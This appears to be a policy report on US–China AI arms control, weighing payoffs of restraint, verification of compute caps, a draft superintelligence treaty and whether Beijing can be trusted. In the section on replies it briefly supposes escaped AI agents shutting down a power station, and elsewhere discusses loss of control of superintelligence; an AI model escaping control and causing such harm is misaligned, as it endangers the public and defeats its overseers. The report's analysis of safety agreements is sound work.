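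Both governments do best if both restrain, but restraining alone is the worst outcome, so each government's choice depends on the probability *p* that the other will restrain. Suppose a government's payoff is 4 if both restrain, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it restrains alone. On average, restraint is then worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing only when *p* is at least 2/3. A government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60 percent should therefore race, even though it would prefer that neither did.

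Verification can make restraint less risky. If a government finds out early that its rival is cheating, it can start to catch up sooner, so restraining alone might be worth 1 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and makes sense when *p* is at least 1/2, so the government at 60 percent would now sign.

But inspectors also see things they did not come to check. Suppose the exposed secrets reduce the value of restraint by *c*, to 1 + 3*p* − *c*. The threshold then becomes (1 + *c*)/2, which is lower than the two-thirds threshold without inspections only if *c* is below 1/3. If *c* is 0.2, the threshold is 60 percent. If *c* is 0.5, it is 75 percent, and the government would be readier to restrain without inspections.

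Both governments have to pass this test, and each has its own reason to think inspection would harm it. American companies are ahead, so a Chinese inspector might learn how China could catch up. Chinese officials might have to reveal how few good chips China has, or how many of those were smuggled in. If the harm from inspection were 0.1 for Washington and 0.5 for Beijing, a 60 percent chance of restraint would be enough to get Washington to sign, but not Beijing.

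All this assumes that racing alone is worth less than shared restraint. If racing alone is worth 5 instead, the choice to race is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. That is more than restraint is worth at any value of *p*, either without verification (4*p*) or with it (1 + 3*p*), so a government does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back. Trump's remark that "whoever wins with AI wins", quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), comes close to this view if he meant it literally. The evidence that Beijing sees AI this way is weaker.

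Even then, restraint can be the better choice if the two governments face the same decision repeatedly and each can see what the other did last time. A government that cheats gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, because its rival stops restraining itself, whereas steady restraint brings 4 each time. With these numbers, a government gains nothing by cheating if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This holds only if neither government can win so decisively in one round that there is no next one. The belief that superintelligence would give one side lasting dominance is therefore especially harmful to agreements, whether or not it is true.

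Jervis's conditions for cooperation fit the example well. He argued that states cooperate more easily when being cheated does them little harm, when cheating brings little gain and when each side expects the other to cooperate. He thought it also helped if defence had the advantage over attack and if others could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI meets the last condition poorly, because a model that finds a flaw for engineers to repair can find the same flaw for a hacker. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may reach very different conclusions about who is ahead.

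Incident warnings and testing methods largely escape the dilemma. A government that tests its models while its rival doesn't has lost very little.

### Why arms control is so rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the monitoring itself. The paper says mistrust, which people often blame, cannot be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to prove it is keeping an agreement can let the other side check. With enough monitoring, neither side would need to trust the other.

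In their model, one state may arm secretly, and the other may respond by arming itself or going to war. An agreement saves both states the cost of that conflict, and the monitoring state can use part of the saving to reward the other for complying. The reward deters cheating only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. But monitoring must not give the monitoring state so great a military advantage that it is tempted to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no agreement can work.

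Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because, they argue, it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count from outside. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

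China today has something in common with both Iraq and Britain, since its leaders suspect that Americans want to weaken the Party and would rather not reveal their weaknesses in chips. If Coe and Vaynman are right, better personal relations between Trump and Xi will not bring a cap on AI much closer, because opening up would be just as risky for China. A way of checking compliance that revealed less would help more.

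### What verifying a compute cap would take

Large AI models need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares these chips with nuclear materials and equipment. Each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. To check a cap, a government would still need answers to several questions, some of which would be much harder for Beijing to give than others.

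| What the other side must know | How it could find out | What this could expose in China |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips exist | A registry with a number for each chip, records of every transfer, random audits | How much Chinese factories really produce; smuggled Nvidia chips |
| Where the large clusters are | Satellites, electricity use, surprise inspections | Military and intelligence sites |
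| Whether chips are training a new model | Checks built into the chips, or inspectors beside them | Models, training methods and customers' data |
| Whether anyone is working on forbidden methods | Interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers | State and company secrets |

Satellite monitoring would probably be the easiest kind for Beijing to accept, since Beijing cannot prevent it. Analysts can use satellite images to find a large data centre and often to estimate its power supply, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

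Some methods are designed to answer only that question. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with undeclared training. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating. In the example above, such a scheme would keep *c* low. But both sides would have to trust the chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned the security of Nvidia's H20, and American officials would be at least as suspicious of a check built by Huawei.

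The PLA's computers would be the hardest problem, and the United States has the same difficulty with its classified networks. If the agreement exempted these systems, either government could move forbidden training onto them, but covering them would require access that no army readily gives. Beijing would also resist interviews with researchers. A state that reportedly limits the travel of DeepSeek employees is unlikely to let them talk freely to foreign inspectors, and the MSS would regard a whistleblower as a spy.

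A cap on the size or number of data centres would be easier to check from outside, much as the interwar powers could count each other's warships. But it would be crude, because the same data centres also run the ordinary services that Beijing wants in every factory and county office under AI Plus. A cap low enough to stop dangerous training could hold those services back too. Developers might also evade a cap on size by spreading their training over many small sites.

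### A detailed treaty and its critics

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty is meant to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

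The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first executive council. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and that if just the two countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two governments would therefore press the rest of the world to join by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions.

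The main rules would be:

- **Training:** nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> needs approval and monitoring, and anything smaller is free.
- **Chips:** any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.
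- **Research:** governments ban work that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating easier.
- **Enforcement:** members can use sanctions and visa bans and, if these fail, disrupt a forbidden project.

People could keep using existing models, but the limits on new ones are very tight. China's draft export rules and California's frontier law both start at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek trained R1, its breakthrough January 2025 model, with about four times the maximum. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and better methods keep making models of a given size more capable.

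The treaty's proponents acknowledge that it would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt companies and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist, and offer a version that governments could adopt in stages.

Critics doubt that such an agreement would work even with political will. Rendall and colleagues, who share the fear of superintelligence, question whether states would accept enough monitoring. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware, so a limit on chips would only delay the danger. That is presumably why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research too, but research is much harder to inspect than chips.

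MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the current talks should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms, because the two countries lack the minimum trust these require. They also reject a milder proposal from Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who wants agreements that constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. McGuire would tighten chip controls at the same time, which would add to Beijing's suspicions.

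Beijing would also object that a freeze preserved the American lead, while Washington would object to giving up the chance to extend it. Both objections are reasonable, and a treaty would have to offer each side something else in return.

Belfield proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, and an agreement under which only countries with certified rules could import the best chips. Access to those chips could appeal to a country short of compute, but the incentive weakens as China makes more of its own. Bessent told CNBC in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 while China built up its own supply, though he thought the country was probably many years behind. Beijing would also notice that its rivals controlled most of the chips, and therefore the reward for joining.

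The more modest first steps in Belfield's plan look better suited to present conditions. He proposes that companies tell their own government before they begin a very large training run. The two governments could then exchange these notices without having to open a data centre or limit any model. China and Russia already notify each other before missile launches, so the idea would not be new to China. Exchanging notices would make a surprise less likely, though it would not stop anyone from racing.

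### The case against trusting Beijing

Many sceptics think that China would use negotiations to buy time. The side that is behind gains if the leader slows down, and it can keep talking while its engineers catch up. China would be following an old practice of seeking advantage through arms talks. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, disarmament and stability as the three main purposes of such talks, and describes how President Nixon's government combined several purposes in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

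NIPP, an American defence think tank, also doubts that hostile governments will limit the capabilities they most need (NIPP 2026). It warns that the US government becomes so attached to the negotiating process that it hesitates to accuse others of cheating and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, an agreement with weak verification could restrain only the United States.

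Sceptics most often cite the cyber pledge of September 2015, in which Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. They also set up a hotline and regular talks on cybercrime. The American security firm FireEye found that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply by mid-2016. But by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, and prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to the MSS with a long campaign of theft from companies.

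The example shows that China can stop keeping a promise when relations worsen and the two sides have not agreed on a way to check compliance. It is less clear that China never intended to keep this one. Break-ins began to fall in 2014, before the pledge, so other causes must have played a part, including Xi's campaign to tighten control of the PLA. Obama's government had also been preparing sanctions just before Xi's visit. Beijing may have complied for as long as it feared them, and by 2018 Trump had started a trade war anyway.

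Another objection is that China has no independent regulator to enforce an agreement. The CAC is an office of the Party, so it could not punish a company for a violation the leadership had ordered. Local officials might also protect a successful developer without orders. During the air pollution campaign that began in 2013, some officials in northern China under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. Beijing got better results after it sent its own inspection teams.

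If the Party's leaders wanted to keep an agreement, their power over companies and local governments would help, and Chinese regulators could do quickly what might take Congress years. If the leaders decided to cheat, no Chinese institution would stop them or warn foreigners, so outside checks matter more in China than in a country with independent courts and newspapers. Such checks are possible, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects some of China's civilian nuclear plants, but those plants do not hold the secrets of the country's most valuable companies.

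### The replies

Many agreements do not depend on trust. Chinese leaders don't need to be honest to want a warning before escaped American AI agents shut down a power station, or to want their own generals to keep control of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. This reasoning works well for incident warnings and testing methods, but not for caps, where a government could want everyone else to obey and still gain by cheating.

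Defenders of agreements also point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their weapons even as they threatened to destroy each other. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits their treaties with making the competition more stable and predictable. The United States and Russia have cut their nuclear arsenals by more than four-fifths since the 1980s.

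US-Soviet arms control is a weaker precedent for an AI agreement with China than it looks. The main treaties came after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in nuclear weapons, so accepting limits did not keep it behind the United States. China has never accepted a negotiated limit on its own nuclear arsenal. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and it might well do the same with talks on AI.

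The political scientist Alex Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the Cold War's false alarms made governments much more open to arms control. His doubt is a reason to question some people's hope that a frightening accident would change the two governments' minds. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty at home, caused by a change of leaders or social unrest, can make agreements between enemies possible. Washington has such uncertainty now, with a new Congress about to take office, but there is less sign of it in Beijing.

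Finally, the United States also has a record of reversals. It left the 1972 missile defence treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, though it accused Russia of breaking the last one first. Its chip rules for China have changed direction several times. MacCarthy and Schonander report that in June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable model three days after its release and later lifted the restriction. Chinese negotiators can reasonably wonder whether a promise from Trump would survive another dispute with Beijing or last beyond his presidency.

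Both countries have also let existing contacts lapse. According to a think tank's count reported in *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025), most of the more than 90 channels between the two governments went inactive during Trump's first term. China then cut several of the few remaining military links in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before talks, though the latest American chip rule did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting in Shenzhen.
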